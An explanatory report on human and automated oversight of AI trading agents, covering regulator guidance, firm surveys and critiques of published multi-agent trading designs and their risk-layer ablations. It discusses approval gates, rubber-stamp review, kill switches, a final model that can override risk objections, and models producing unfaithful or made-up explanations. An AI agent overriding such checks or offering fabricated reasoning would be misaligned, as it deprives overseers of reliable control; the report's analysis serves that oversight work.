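In 2026, the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from faulty or misused models, and excluded generative AI and AI agents from it. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for pricing bonds, but not a language model that proposes bond trades. The market access rule still applies to any order the language model sends to a US exchange, because the rule covers orders regardless of which program generates them. However, the bank has no guidance written for agents on how to validate the model's reasoning before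 it proposes any orders.

### Approving every action or only some

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in 2026 that it is unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every agent action. The earlier arithmetic supports this for trading, since dual authorisation of 10,000 orders a day would take 42 reviewers. An agent also takes many actions that are not orders, such as requesting a price or opening a news story, and having people approve each one would remove most of the reason for using it.

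Breeden's view is compatible with that of the FSB, which asks for approval at certain points, not at every step. Under the draft, machines may do most of the active monitoring as long as firms and named individuals remain accountable. But accountability after a loss does not stop the trade that caused it, so a firm that drops approval of individual actions needs another way to stop bad ones, which in trading mostly means fixed limits.

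Another Bank of England official compared agents with older forms of delegation. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the committee that watches for risks to the UK financial system, argued in November 2026 that people have always delegated decisions to others whose aims may differ from their own. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Hall did not call for new regulations but stressed governance, transparency, accountability and agents' compliance with existing rules. The comparison supports the use of limits and audits, which firms developed for human traders. It is less useful for managing the risks of speed, because an agent can repeat a mistake much faster than a human trader can.

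More than 120 organisations and individuals replied to the draft, according to the FSB's list. They include JPMorgan Chase, UBS, the hedge fund association MFA and Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and dealers, asked for the practices to remain principles rather than detailed prescriptions (GFMA, 2026). In its summary of the reply, *Global Correspondence*, GFMA welcomes the idea that firms can adapt existing controls and urges standard-setters to coordinate so that firms do not face conflicting rules.

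Flexibility makes sense because an approval threshold that suits a $20 million fund would not suit a large bank. But flexible principles are hard to compare or enforce. One firm could require human approval for every agent transaction above $10,000, another only for those above $10 million, and both could describe their trigger as clear and risk-based.

The non-profit AI Standards Lab objected that the draft treats vendors' unannounced model updates as a transparency problem and overlooks the danger to the whole system. A flawed update could reach hundreds of institutions at once, much as a faulty CrowdStrike security update disabled computers around the world in 2024. This would be a common-cause error on a larger scale, and human approval at each firm would be a poor defence if the reviewers all relied on summaries from the same model.

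### What firms say they do

The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial conduct regulator. It received 196 responses, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Legal 500 reported that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed AI agents and that 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

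Most of the agents recommend actions and leave people to decide on them and carry them out, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

These percentages describe only the firms that answered, not the whole UK financial sector. Even if the Bank had chosen the 105 firms at random, two positive answers would be consistent with a true share across the sector of about 0.2% to 7%. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the most important ones, so a change at one of them could matter more than a change at dozens of small firms.

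The 2024 edition of the survey, which had 118 respondents, also produced a figure of 2%, but it counted uses of AI instead of firms. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. Roughly a quarter of the partly automated uses were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but involved people in critical or ambiguous ones. Because the two editions counted different things, the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

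Other surveys give different pictures because they ask different people different questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 105 UK firms that completed the full survey | 80% have deployed agents; 2% report broad autonomy |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Financial-sector respondents | 52% have actively adopted agents: 29% in pilots, 23% at a later stage |
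| FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 2026 | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries | 41% use agents; 42% lack defined kill switches for AI models |

The Cambridge figures, reported in Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), count pilots as adoption. A firm testing one agent that summarises documents could therefore count as an adopter, as could a firm whose agents handle thousands of customer payments.

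The survey of 300 banking leaders concerns credit, treasury and risk decisions more than trading. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reported that 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, while only 18% had fully operational governance processes for AI. It also reported that 92% said at least one language model at their bank had been developed or was running outside formal governance. SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the research, sell AI products to banks, and SAS also sells tools for governing them, so both have a commercial interest in finding that banks want more AI and do not yet control it well. Still, respondents who said their bank lacked a kill switch were admitting to a fairly concrete gap.

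Large trading firms describe themselves as cautious, and 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Whether that is true depends heavily on what counts as AI and as a decision. Conventional algorithms at such firms send orders all day without anyone approving each one. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Bridgewater had opened a fund that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, though people oversee it. A firm can therefore truthfully say that AI does not decide its trades even if people see very few of its orders before they go out.

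None of these surveys measured the share of trades that a person approved, but they suggest that many of the people in charge know little about the systems they oversee. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK firms considered most important, and 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts for such systems. Only 24% reported a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, according to 凤凰网. Lewis Silkin noted that the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the reported relationships, which makes shared errors across firms more likely.

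### Why stated practice is weak evidence that oversight works

When a firm reports that people make the final decision, regulators learn who has the authority to refuse a trade, but not how often they refuse or whether they refuse the right ones. The firm would give the same survey answer whether its reviewer read every proposal or clicked "approve" 480 times a day. Firms also supply these answers themselves, and they have little reason to tell their regulators that a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

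The FCA has found gaps in some firms' AI governance. Most respondents to the UK survey had formal governance arrangements for AI, but controls on data before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises. Some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. The FCA did not publish how many firms had these problems.

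Approval records are better evidence than survey answers, but they can also be ambiguous. At the third gate in the earlier example, about 1 order in 2,400 is bad. A careful reviewer who stops 80% of the bad orders and mistakenly refuses 1 good order in 1,000 would refuse, on average, fewer than one of the 480 orders each day. On about half of all days, this reviewer would approve everything, just like someone who never reads the orders. The FSB's suggestion that firms investigate consistent approval is a sensible starting point, but the approval rate may be high simply because the earlier gates work well.

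A firm can learn more by planting bad orders for the reviewer to find, while separate code keeps them from reaching the market. Out of 20 planted orders, the careful reviewer would refuse about 16 and the rubber-stamper none. The planted orders must resemble real mistakes and be few enough that reviewers don't become more alert than usual.

The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. The reports could give regulators more direct evidence, such as which gate stopped a bad action in a near miss and which earlier gates had let it through. They would still leave out unnoticed mistakes, including bad trades that happened to make money.

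## Published designs that give language models the roles of a trading firm

Published designs describe what each role in a trading system receives, what it produces and what happens to the result. These details help identify which step can refuse a trade, something survey answers rarely reveal. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated trading firm in which language models fill every role, including the fund manager who approves the trade, so no human approval is involved.

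### How TradingAgents reaches a decision

The system analyzes one stock on one day. Four analyst models start at the same time, each with its own tools. The sentiment analyst, for example, can search Reddit and X and score the tone of the posts, while the technical analyst can run code to calculate indicators from past prices.

Two researcher models then debate the stock, one instructed to argue for buying it and the other against. A facilitator model sets the number of rounds and picks the prevailing view. The trader model uses all this to write a proposal, three risk models with different attitudes to risk debate it, and the fund manager model makes the final decision.

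| Role | Reads | Writes | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four analysts (company accounts, sentiment, news, price patterns) | Outside data | One report each | Nothing directly, but later roles rely on the reports |
| Bullish and bearish researchers | Analysts' reports and each other's arguments | Arguments for and against the stock | Nothing directly |
| Research facilitator | The debate | The prevailing view | Which view goes forward |
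| Trader | Reports and the prevailing view | Buy, sell or hold, with reasons | Size and timing of the trade |
| Risk-seeking, neutral and conservative risk models | The trader's decision and reasons | Arguments and suggested adjustments | Nothing without the fund manager |
| Fund manager | The risk discussion | The final decision | Any part of the trader's decision |

The roles share most of this information as written reports in a common record. Xiao and colleagues chose reports because long conversations between models can lose or distort details. They allow free conversation only in the two debates. One decision takes 11 calls to language models and more than 20 calls to other tools.

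TauricResearch, the research group behind *TradingAgents*, says on its *TradingAgents* page that the experiments used OpenAI's o1-preview for demanding work and the faster gpt-4o for simpler tasks. Several roles therefore share a model as well as the same four reports, which makes common-cause errors more likely.

### Two mistakes in the published log

To demonstrate the system, Xiao and colleagues published a log of its work on Apple shares for November 19, 2024. The technical analyst reported that the relative strength index (RSI), which compares recent price rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100, had reached 100 on November 5. The analyst took this as a sign that the shares were overbought, meaning they had risen so fast that a fall might follow.

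Missing data almost certainly caused the reading. The price data began on November 4, so on November 5 the program had only one price change. If that change is a rise, even of one cent, the RSI is 100.

The log's commodity channel index (CCI) also points to this fault. The CCI divides the gap between the latest price and the average price by 0.015 times the average gap between each price and that average. With only two prices, the two gaps are equal, so any rise gives 1 / 0.015, or 66.67. The log has no value for November 4 and exactly 66.67 for November 5. The peak of 133.33 on November 7 is the highest value the formula can give with four days of prices. The analyst also linked this peak to overbought conditions.

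All three risk models treated the shares as overbought. The risk-seeking model interpreted the readings as a sign of upward momentum, the conservative one as a reason to wait, and the neutral one as a sign that the price could go either way. They shared the error because they all used the same indicators, despite their different approaches to risk.

The log also contains a distortion of the kind that written reports were meant to prevent. The news analyst reported that the portfolios of two investment firms had grown in value and included large holdings in technology companies such as Apple. The bullish researcher turned this into a claim that major investment firms were increasing their holdings in Apple. The bearish researcher disputed several other points but not this one. A debate can miss such mistakes when, as here, the models argue about what the evidence means for the shares and none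 is assigned to check the evidence itself. One log is not enough to establish how often this happens.

### Whether the fund manager has a veto

In a description of the project by TauricResearch, the final model, now called the portfolio manager, can approve or reject the proposed transaction, and approved orders go to a simulated exchange. But in the original design, the manager can also rewrite the trader's decision. It can change a hold to a purchase that no other model reviews, and it can approve a trade even if all three risk models object.

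TradingAgents has one decision-maker at the end, and the roles before it advise. The design is therefore not a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, where every level has to approve, so the earlier arithmetic for three independent gates does not apply.

mai0313's *Risk manager*, documentation for a modified copy of the released code, includes the source code for this last step. The program gives the final model the trader's plan, the transcript of the risk debate and recommendations from up to two similar past situations. It uses the analysts' reports only to find those past situations, so the final model never sees the reports. The model can't compare a figure in the debate with its source, and whatever text it returns becomes the final decision, with no numerical check.

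Xiao and colleagues write that the risk team keeps trading within predefined limits, but they give no figures for those limits. There is no mention of a cap on position size or of human approval in TauricResearch's *Changelog* (2026), which covers releases up to April 2026, or in the notes for the July and August releases. The code may contain unlisted checks, but it would be odd to leave a cap on losses or positions out of a trading system's release notes.

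The releases did change how the program handles the final decision. Since March 2026, the portfolio manager has chosen from five ratings: buy, overweight, hold, underweight and sell. Since an April release, a fixed rule rather than another model call has extracted the rating from the manager's text. This makes the extraction more predictable but doesn't test whether the rating is sensible.

TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.4.0*, released in August, returns the word "REVIEW" when the program cannot read the manager's rating. Previously, the program recorded a hold, so if the manager had meant "sell" but formatted the answer badly, an account that followed the rating would have kept the shares. The change could bring a person into the process if whoever connects the program to a broker writes code that stops at "REVIEW" and alerts someone.

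Other fixes addressed roles that were in the design but lacked the information they needed. Before a March 2026 release, the risk manager read the wrong source for the report on the company's accounts. Before the August release, the trader did not receive the technical report on prices, even though its output could include entry and stop-loss prices. In both cases the models could still produce fluent decisions, so a user who read only the output might not have noticed the problem.

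### The three-month backtest

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on data from January 1 to March 29, 2024, and reported results for three stocks. They compared it with buying and holding the shares and with four simple trading rules based on price patterns. The last row of the table shows the annualised return, recalculated by treating the test period as a quarter of a year.

| | Apple | Alphabet (Google) | Amazon |
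|---|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents: return | 26.62% | 24.36% | 23.21% |
| Best return among the simple strategies | 2.05% | 7.78% | 17.1% |
| TradingAgents: Sharpe ratio | 8.21 | 6.39 | 5.60 |
| TradingAgents: maximum drawdown | 0.91% | 1.69% | 2.11% |
| Smallest drawdown among the simple strategies | 0.86% | 1.22% | 0.82% |
| Return of the strategy with that drawdown | 0.57% | 6.20% | −0.77% |
| TradingAgents: annualised return as reported | 30.5% | 27.58% | 24.90% |
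| TradingAgents: annualised return by the paper's own formula | 157% | 139% | 130% |

On each stock, at least one simple rule with no risk team had a smaller drawdown than TradingAgents, though these rules earned much less. A small drawdown is therefore weak evidence that the risk team helps. Xiao and colleagues credit the debates among the risk models with keeping the drawdown manageable, but they did not run the system without those debates. The good results could equally have come from the analysts, the trader or favourable months.

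The results are also unusually good. In the Apple test, the account never fell more than 0.91% below an earlier peak, during a quarter in which holding the shares lost 5.23%. Xiao and colleagues regard a Sharpe ratio above 3 as excellent, and acknowledge that the system's ratio was higher than they expected. They checked the sequence of decisions for calculation errors and concluded that the system had few pullbacks in the period, which describes the result more than it explains it. Holding Amazon shares had a Sharpe ratio of 3.53 in the same test, so an excellent ratio over three months can come from owning the right stock at the right time.

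The reported annualised returns are wrong if the test lasted three months. The paper's formula is (1 + R)^(1/N) − 1, where R is the return over the test and N is its length in years. For Apple, with N = 0.25, this gives 1.2662⁴ − 1, or 157%. The reported 30.5% would require a test of about 10.6 months. Amazon's figures would require about 11.3 months, so no single test length fits both stocks.

On the project's website, Xiao and colleagues give the trading period as June to November 2024, with the same results. A six-month period does not match the reported annual figures either, since Apple's return would then annualise to 60%. The earlier dates are more plausible for the returns themselves, because the log from November 2024 shows that Apple gained 23.66% over the previous 26 weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a loss from holding the shares between June and November.

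The table in the paper has smaller errors too. One simple rule lost 0.58% on Alphabet but is listed with an annualised return of plus 0.58%. Its Sharpe ratio and drawdown are identical to another rule's, which suggests a copying mistake. The text gives the drawdown as no more than 2%, but the figure for Amazon is 2.11%. These errors don't prove that the main returns are wrong, but they are a good reason to want someone else to reproduce them.

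Reproducing the published results with the released code is also difficult, because the code has sometimes let backtests use information from the future. TauricResearch's *TradingAgents v0.3.1*, from July 2026, fixed a filter that had let company reports with later dates into historical runs. The August release fixed further leaks, including one that showed the models current social media posts in tests of past dates. Xiao and colleagues state that their agents used only data available on each trading day. They ran their tests before the code became public in June 2025, so these faults may not have affected their results.

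### FinCon's manager and its risk alert

Yu, Yao and colleagues presented a differently structured design, *FINCON*, at the 2024 NeurIPS AI conference. Each of its seven types of analyst handles one kind of source or task, such as news, company filings or recordings of calls in which executives discuss their results. The analysts send their findings to a manager model instead of debating, and Yu and colleagues call this manager the sole decision-maker. They argue that long discussions among many models are slow and expensive, and that a clear hierarchy avoids much of the cost.

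A separate component of FinCon monitors risk using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which it calculates as the average of the worst 1% of daily profits and losses. Over 200 days, that is the average of the worst two. If the account lost $40,000 and $30,000 on those days, CVaR is −$35,000. A new loss of $50,000 would then lower it to −$45,000.

In FinCon, a sudden drop in CVaR sends an alert to the manager model, which is then supposed to trade cautiously that day. The program measures the drop, but the response depends on the model, and Yu and colleagues describe no rule that blocks a risky order if the model proposes one anyway. The alert also comes after the losses, so it cannot stop the trade that caused them. The test period had only about 170 trading days, so the worst 1% is one or two days, and a single bad day could change CVaR a great deal.

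Code has more control when FinCon manages several stocks. The manager chooses buy, sell or hold for each one, where "sell" means betting on a fall. A conventional optimiser then sets the amounts by weighing expected returns against risk, so the manager cannot enlarge a position by arguing for it. The weight must be between 0 and 1 for a stock marked "buy", between −1 and 0 for "sell", and zero for "hold". But a weight of 1 is a very loose limit compared with the 3% cap in the earlier example of a $20 million fund.

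FinCon also changes its own instructions during training. The program runs through the same historical period several times, and a model compares the more profitable run with the less profitable one and rewrites the instructions for later runs. The rewriting stops before the test period. In a real firm, new instructions would amount to a change of strategy, but Yu and colleagues do not describe anyone approving them. They did test FinCon with and without its risk components, which Xiao and colleagues did not do for TradingAgents.

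### A design in which models advise and rules trade

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives language models much less power. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores company news and, separately, the state of the economy. Ordinary code does the rest, ranking about 160 companies by how much their shares have risen over one and three months, aiming to hold ten of the leaders, and sending the orders.

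The size of each selected stock's holding depends on 0.95r + 0.05(c/100)², where r is larger for shares that have risen more and c is a score from 0 to 100 that combines several measures. The news model's score has a nominal weight of 0.15 within c. If good news raised c from 50 to 65, the result would rise by only about 0.009. The code then limits each stock's target to 25% of the portfolio and keeps up to 20% in cash, depending partly on the economic model's score.

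A persuasive argument has almost no effect in this system, because the code reads only the fields it expects and ignores any advice in the text about how much to buy. If a model's reply is unusable, the code substitutes a score from a fixed rule. The drawback is that a useful warning also has little effect. If the news model found strong evidence of fraud at one of the fastest-rising companies, it could give the company a low score and slightly reduce the holding, but it could not stop the purchase.

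Fixed rules did not prevent large losses. Jia and colleagues ran the system in a paper account, which uses simulated money, from March 11 to August 28, 2026. The account gained 34.5%, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, but its maximum drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund. The language models did not affect these results, because the account used the substitute scores throughout. The 25% cap limits the loss from any one company, but ten fast-rising stocks can easily fall together, and the system does not limit how many come from the same industry. Early versions of the rules also allowed the account to borrow, but a later version added a check on available cash.

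### Who can refuse a trade in each design

| | TradingAgents | FinCon | Jia and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the trade | Trader model | Manager model | Code, with scores from two models |
| Who can refuse it | Fund manager model, which can also rewrite it | No separate reviewer; the manager receives alerts | No model; code skips trades that are too small or exceed available cash |
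| What code enforces | The order of the steps; the reading of the final rating | When to send an alert; the direction and maximum weight of each holding | Choice of stocks, 25% target cap, cash reserve, orders |
| Where a person enters | Chooses the stock and date, and decides how to use the result | Sets up the data and training | Writes and revises the rules |

None of the three designs has a model reviewer that can only approve or reject orders, with code that holds each order until the reviewer approves it. Such a reviewer could act on the evidence of fraud in the example above, but it could not start or enlarge a trade. It would need its own source of data to catch a mistake like the RSI reading.

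Developers could add a person to any of these designs fairly easily. The designs are research systems, not products for managing clients' money. TauricResearch presents TradingAgents as a research framework and warns users not to treat it as investment advice.

### The case for readable reasoning, and its limits

TradingAgents records its reports, tool calls and arguments in ordinary language, so a trader can follow the steps and correct the system. Xiao and colleagues see this readability as a major advantage over older machine-learning systems, whose decisions can be almost impossible to interpret. They also cite research in which debate between models improved reasoning and factual accuracy, and they expect opposing views to produce more balanced decisions.

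The Apple log supports part of this argument. A reader who knows how the RSI works can spot the suspicious value of 100 and trace it to the technical analyst. A system that output only "buy" would have hidden the error. Readable records help reviewers find bad data, wrong calculations and claims that changed between one role and the next.

They are much less reliable as an account of why the system made a decision. A language model can write a plausible reason for a choice that depended on something else, such as the order of the arguments or the wording of its instructions. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats faithfulness together with hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

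Until April 2026, the language models in the released TradingAgents code could produce made-up lessons from past trades when the memory was empty. Until August, the model that opened a debate could also generate its opponent's argument before the opponent had made one. In either case, a reviewer would have read a clear explanation based partly on events that never happened.

Jia and colleagues found that changing the fields their models had to fill in could alter the models' recommendations. The change made the reports shorter and easier for the code to read, but a report's length has no bearing on whether a stock is a good investment. A model's explanation of its recommendation would be unlikely to mention the length.

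Human traders also give reasons that are incomplete or invented afterwards, and firms still ask for them because they give a reviewer something to check. This is a good reason to keep the log, but not to approve a trade because its explanation sounds convincing. A better test is to change the fact cited in the explanation and run the system again. If the fund manager agent cites strong profits as its reason for buying, but still buys when the profits in the report are halved, profits were probably not decisive.

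Even checking the facts takes time, because the Apple log runs to several thousand words for one stock on one day. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 16 minutes to read a 4,000-word log, and could read 30 in an eight-hour day without checking any of the sources. The reviewer in the earlier example, who spent one minute on each order, would read about a sixteenth of each log.

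## Experiments that remove or vary the risk layer

The published designs do not show whether their risk roles are useful. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing one component, running the rest of the system on the same data and comparing the results. Removing a risk control has often made drawdowns larger, but it has raised returns in some tests and lowered them in others. Several researchers report only one result for each version, so chance may explain much of what they found.

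A risk layer can change an account's results in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can raise returns. It can lower exposure, as the earlier rule did by keeping half the account in the bank. It can also catch errors, which means refusing bad trades more often than good ones. Firms add reviewers mainly to catch errors, but returns and drawdowns don't measure that directly. A better measure would be to compare what all the trades the layer refused or reduced would have earned with what the trades it let through did earn.

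### Removing or tightening a position cap

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) contains the most extensive ablation of a fixed control. Although the paper is mainly about language models, the agent in this experiment is a conventional program that follows price trends and uses economic and news signals. Its risk gate caps each position as a share of the account and limits how much the agent trades. Xue ran the agent in three randomly generated markets, each with three assets and 120 decisions.

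| Average result | No gate | 50% cap | 35% cap (default) | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 46.8% | 45.9% | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| Volatility | 10.3% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Maximum drawdown | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Sharpe ratio | 7.95 | 7.88 | 7.70 | 7.14 |

Each tighter cap lowered return, volatility and drawdown, as lower exposure would. The Sharpe ratio also fell, because return shrank proportionally more than volatility.

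The simulated market rejected an average of 62.3 orders without the gate and 22.0 with the gate at its default cap. It rejects orders only after they have passed the gate, so the gate probably lowered the count by cutting orders to a size the market could fill, not by catching 40 bad trades. The simulator's own limits still applied in the version with no gate.

Xue then compared the two versions in 120 generated markets with different trends, volatility and sudden jumps. The gate lowered the return by 4.5 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 5.9) and the drawdown by 1.5 points. It reduced the drawdown in 80% of the markets but raised the return in only 22.5%. These are the most statistically reliable results on a risk gate, but the markets are artificial, and following trends works so well in them that the agent's Sharpe ratio is near 8. When most trades make money,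 almost any limit on trading will lower the return.

The results were much less consistent on real prices. Xue tested weekly decisions on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum from May 2021 to May 2026, and then on four overlapping two-year periods.

| Period | Return with gate | Return without | Drawdown with gate | Drawdown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five years | 13.6% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
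| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

Over the full five years, the gate improved both return and drawdown. But it raised the return in only one of the four shorter periods, and in the last two it made both measures worse. A researcher's recommendation would therefore have depended on the test period, since the gate looked beneficial in 2021–2023 and harmful in 2024–2026.

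The number of times a gate intervenes doesn't measure how many errors it catches either. In another of Xue's tests, with 51 US stocks and 40 hourly decisions, the gate adjusted all 2,040 position targets of a portfolio that held equal amounts of every stock. That portfolio gained 0.7%. The gate adjusted 672 targets of the trend-following agent, which lost 1.4%.

### Comparing a risk layer with plain cash

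Comparing the layer with a rule that always keeps some money in cash can separate the effect of lower exposure from that of better judgement. Jia and colleagues made this comparison with their rule-based system. In one version, the language model that assesses the economy also decided how much cash to hold. Over 119 trading days from March to August 2026, that version returned 3.1 percentage points more than a baseline without language models.

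Jia and colleagues then replaced the model's decision with a constant 5% in cash. This version returned 3.3 points more than the baseline, compared with 3.1 points more for the model's version. A constant could do the same job because the model had given the same recommendation on nearly every date, which the code translated into 5% cash. Both estimates were very uncertain, with 95% intervals from about −2 to +17 or +18 points. Without the constant-cash version, the model's gain could easily have been mistaken for skill in judging the economy.

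The drawdowns in that experiment were nearly identical, at 26% to 27%, so its result is about returns. But the same comparison can test whether a lower drawdown reflects anything more than having less money invested. In Xue's generated markets, keeping about 14% of the ungated account in cash would have cut its drawdown from 2.9% to roughly 2.5%, matching the default gate, and returned about 40%, slightly less than the gate's 42.3%. Matching the gate's volatility instead would have taken only 5% in cash and returned about 44.5%, slightly more than the gate. By these rough calculations, the default gate did about as well as holding some cash. The 20% cap did worse, returning 24.3%, compared with about 29% for an account holding enough cash to match the cap's drawdown.

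On real prices, trading with the gate lost 15.9% in 2021–2023, while holding enough cash to match the gate's drawdown would have lost about 25%. But in 2022–2024, the same cash rule would have returned about 38%, more than twice the return with the gate.

### Removing an automatic stop-loss

*TradingGroup* (Tian, Salim and Xue, 2025) tested a fixed control in a system where language models make the trading decisions. Five models handle news, company reports, price forecasts, trading style and the final decision. Separate code automatically sells a position when its loss passes one threshold (a stop-loss) or its gain passes another (a take-profit). The thresholds widen when the stock has been volatile over the previous ten days and also depend on the trading style the model has chosen.

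Tian and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and tested five stocks separately over 127 trading days, from October 2022 to April 2023. They do not report repeated runs.

| Stock | Return with risk module | Return without | Drawdown with module | Drawdown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 25.7% | −14.4% | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Amazon | 40.5% | 9.4% | 2.1% | 17.9% |
| Microsoft | 20.3% | 17.5% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
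| Coinbase | 70.6% | 50.7% | 21.5% | 21.1% |
| Netflix | 20.5% | 53.2% | 15.0% | 11.1% |

Lower exposure alone cannot explain the Tesla result, because holding less of a losing position would shrink the loss but not turn it into a 25.7% gain. The module may have sold at good moments, or the gain may have been luck. The system usually puts all its available cash into the stock when it buys, so one or two forced sales could account for most of the difference. On Netflix, the module reduced the return by more than half and made the drawdown larger. A stop-loss can trigger a sale just before a recovery, and a take-profit can close a winning position too early.

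Tian and colleagues also tested a version without the risk module, the style model and two other components. When they added back only the risk module and the style model, the return on Tesla fell from 21.9% to 5.3%. In the full system, the risk module seemed to add 40 percentage points on the same stock over the same months. The components may interact, or the results may vary a lot by chance, and single runs cannot distinguish these explanations.

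### Warnings, true and false

When Yu and colleagues removed the warnings that FinCon's manager model receives after unusually large losses, the return on Alphabet fell from 25.1% to −1.5%, and the return on the Chinese carmaker NIO fell from 17.5% to −52.9%. Both drawdowns grew considerably. For a portfolio of Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer, the return fell from 113.8% to 14.7%, while the drawdown rose only from 16.2% to 17.5%.

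The warnings are supposed to make FinCon's manager cautious, yet the portfolio account ended 1.86 times as large with them as without them, at almost the same drawdown. The warnings may have changed the direction of FinCon's bets as well as their size. Yu and colleagues also removed FinCon's other risk component, which rewrites the manager's instructions during training, and the portfolio's return fell to 28.4%. Removing either component eliminated most of the gain, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

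FinCon's ablation compares warnings with no warnings, so it cannot show whether the warnings' accuracy mattered. Xue tested this by giving five leading language models true risk reports, made-up reports or no reports over 52 weekly decisions. True reports brought some models' proposals closer to the risk limits and improved other models' returns. In some cases, though, returns over the test were higher with made-up reports or no reports. Xue also found that false reports of severe problems could make models excessively cautious, so even a false warning can lower exposure, and probably drawdown.

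### Removing a model that judges other models

*ContestTrade* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a model reviewer. Several research agents propose trades in mainland Chinese shares, and a panel of language models scores the proposals from 1 to 5 on logic, evidence, awareness of risk and consistency. The proposals shown to the panel do not identify the agents that wrote them. The panel's scores, together with each agent's recent results, determine how much money each agent receives. But the panel has no veto, and a good score alone cannot make up for poor results.

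| January to June 2025 | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% | 3.12 | 12.4% |
| Without the judging panel | 50.6% | 2.57 | 13.5% |
| Without competition between research agents | 32.8% | 1.78 | 16.7% |
| Without research tools | 43.8% | 2.08 | 20.6% |

All three components seem to help, but the judging panel had the smallest effect. Allocating money by results mattered more than the panel for the return, and access to research tools mattered more for the drawdown. This fits the theoretical prediction that new data adds more than another opinion on the same data. Zhao and colleagues ran a single backtest with DeepSeek's models. They acknowledge that firmer conclusions would require more periods and repeated runs.

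### How much results vary by chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs of an identical trading system can end with different returns. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) measured this variation before removing any part of their test system. The system is a committee of roles, all run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that manages a simulated $1 million in US stocks. It made 26 decisions, one every two weeks, from June 2025 to June 2026. The average Sharpe ratio was 2.26, and the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.42.

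Qu and Chen then removed six modules one at a time, including the system's memory, its news analysis and its estimates of trading costs. The average Sharpe ratio rose every time, by between 0.09 and 0.66. Qu and Chen consider it implausible that every module did harm, and after each removal at least one run stayed within the range of normal variation. Even a version without news, memory, reflection or quantitative optimisation was indistinguishable from the full system by Sharpe ratio.

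The modules may still affect returns. With a standard deviation of 0.42 between runs, it would take about 70 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 in the Sharpe ratio, and Qu and Chen had far fewer. If ContestTrade varies as much between runs, the difference between two runs of the same version would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Removing the judging panel changed ContestTrade's Sharpe ratio by 0.55, which is less than that standard deviation.

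Miyazaki, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, ran each version of their system 50 times. GPT-4o models scored 100 large Japanese companies every month from September 2023 to November 2025, and the system bought the highest-scoring shares and bet against the lowest-scoring ones. The system has no risk role, but its analyst models send their output to a manager model, much as in a role pipeline.

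Miyazaki and colleagues removed five analysts one at a time and tested five portfolio sizes. When the analysts had detailed instructions, removing any one of four raised the Sharpe ratio at every size, by 0.12 to 0.50. Removing the fifth, which analyzed price patterns, lowered the ratio at four of the five sizes. With vaguer instructions, removing the news analyst lowered the ratio at every size, although removing it had raised the ratio under detailed instructions. An extra role can therefore make decisions worse, and its value depends on how the other roles use its reports.

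Fifty runs reduce the uncertainty from the model's random variation, but all of them cover the same 27 months of prices. Different market conditions could favour different analysts.

### Differences that returns don't reveal

Qu and Chen found clearer differences between the versions in costs and behaviour. Removing the cost estimates raised actual trading costs by 10%, and removing both the estimates and a trade-planning component raised costs by 18%. The most stripped-down version produced about half as much analysis, considered about half as many signals, and proposed the largest trades.

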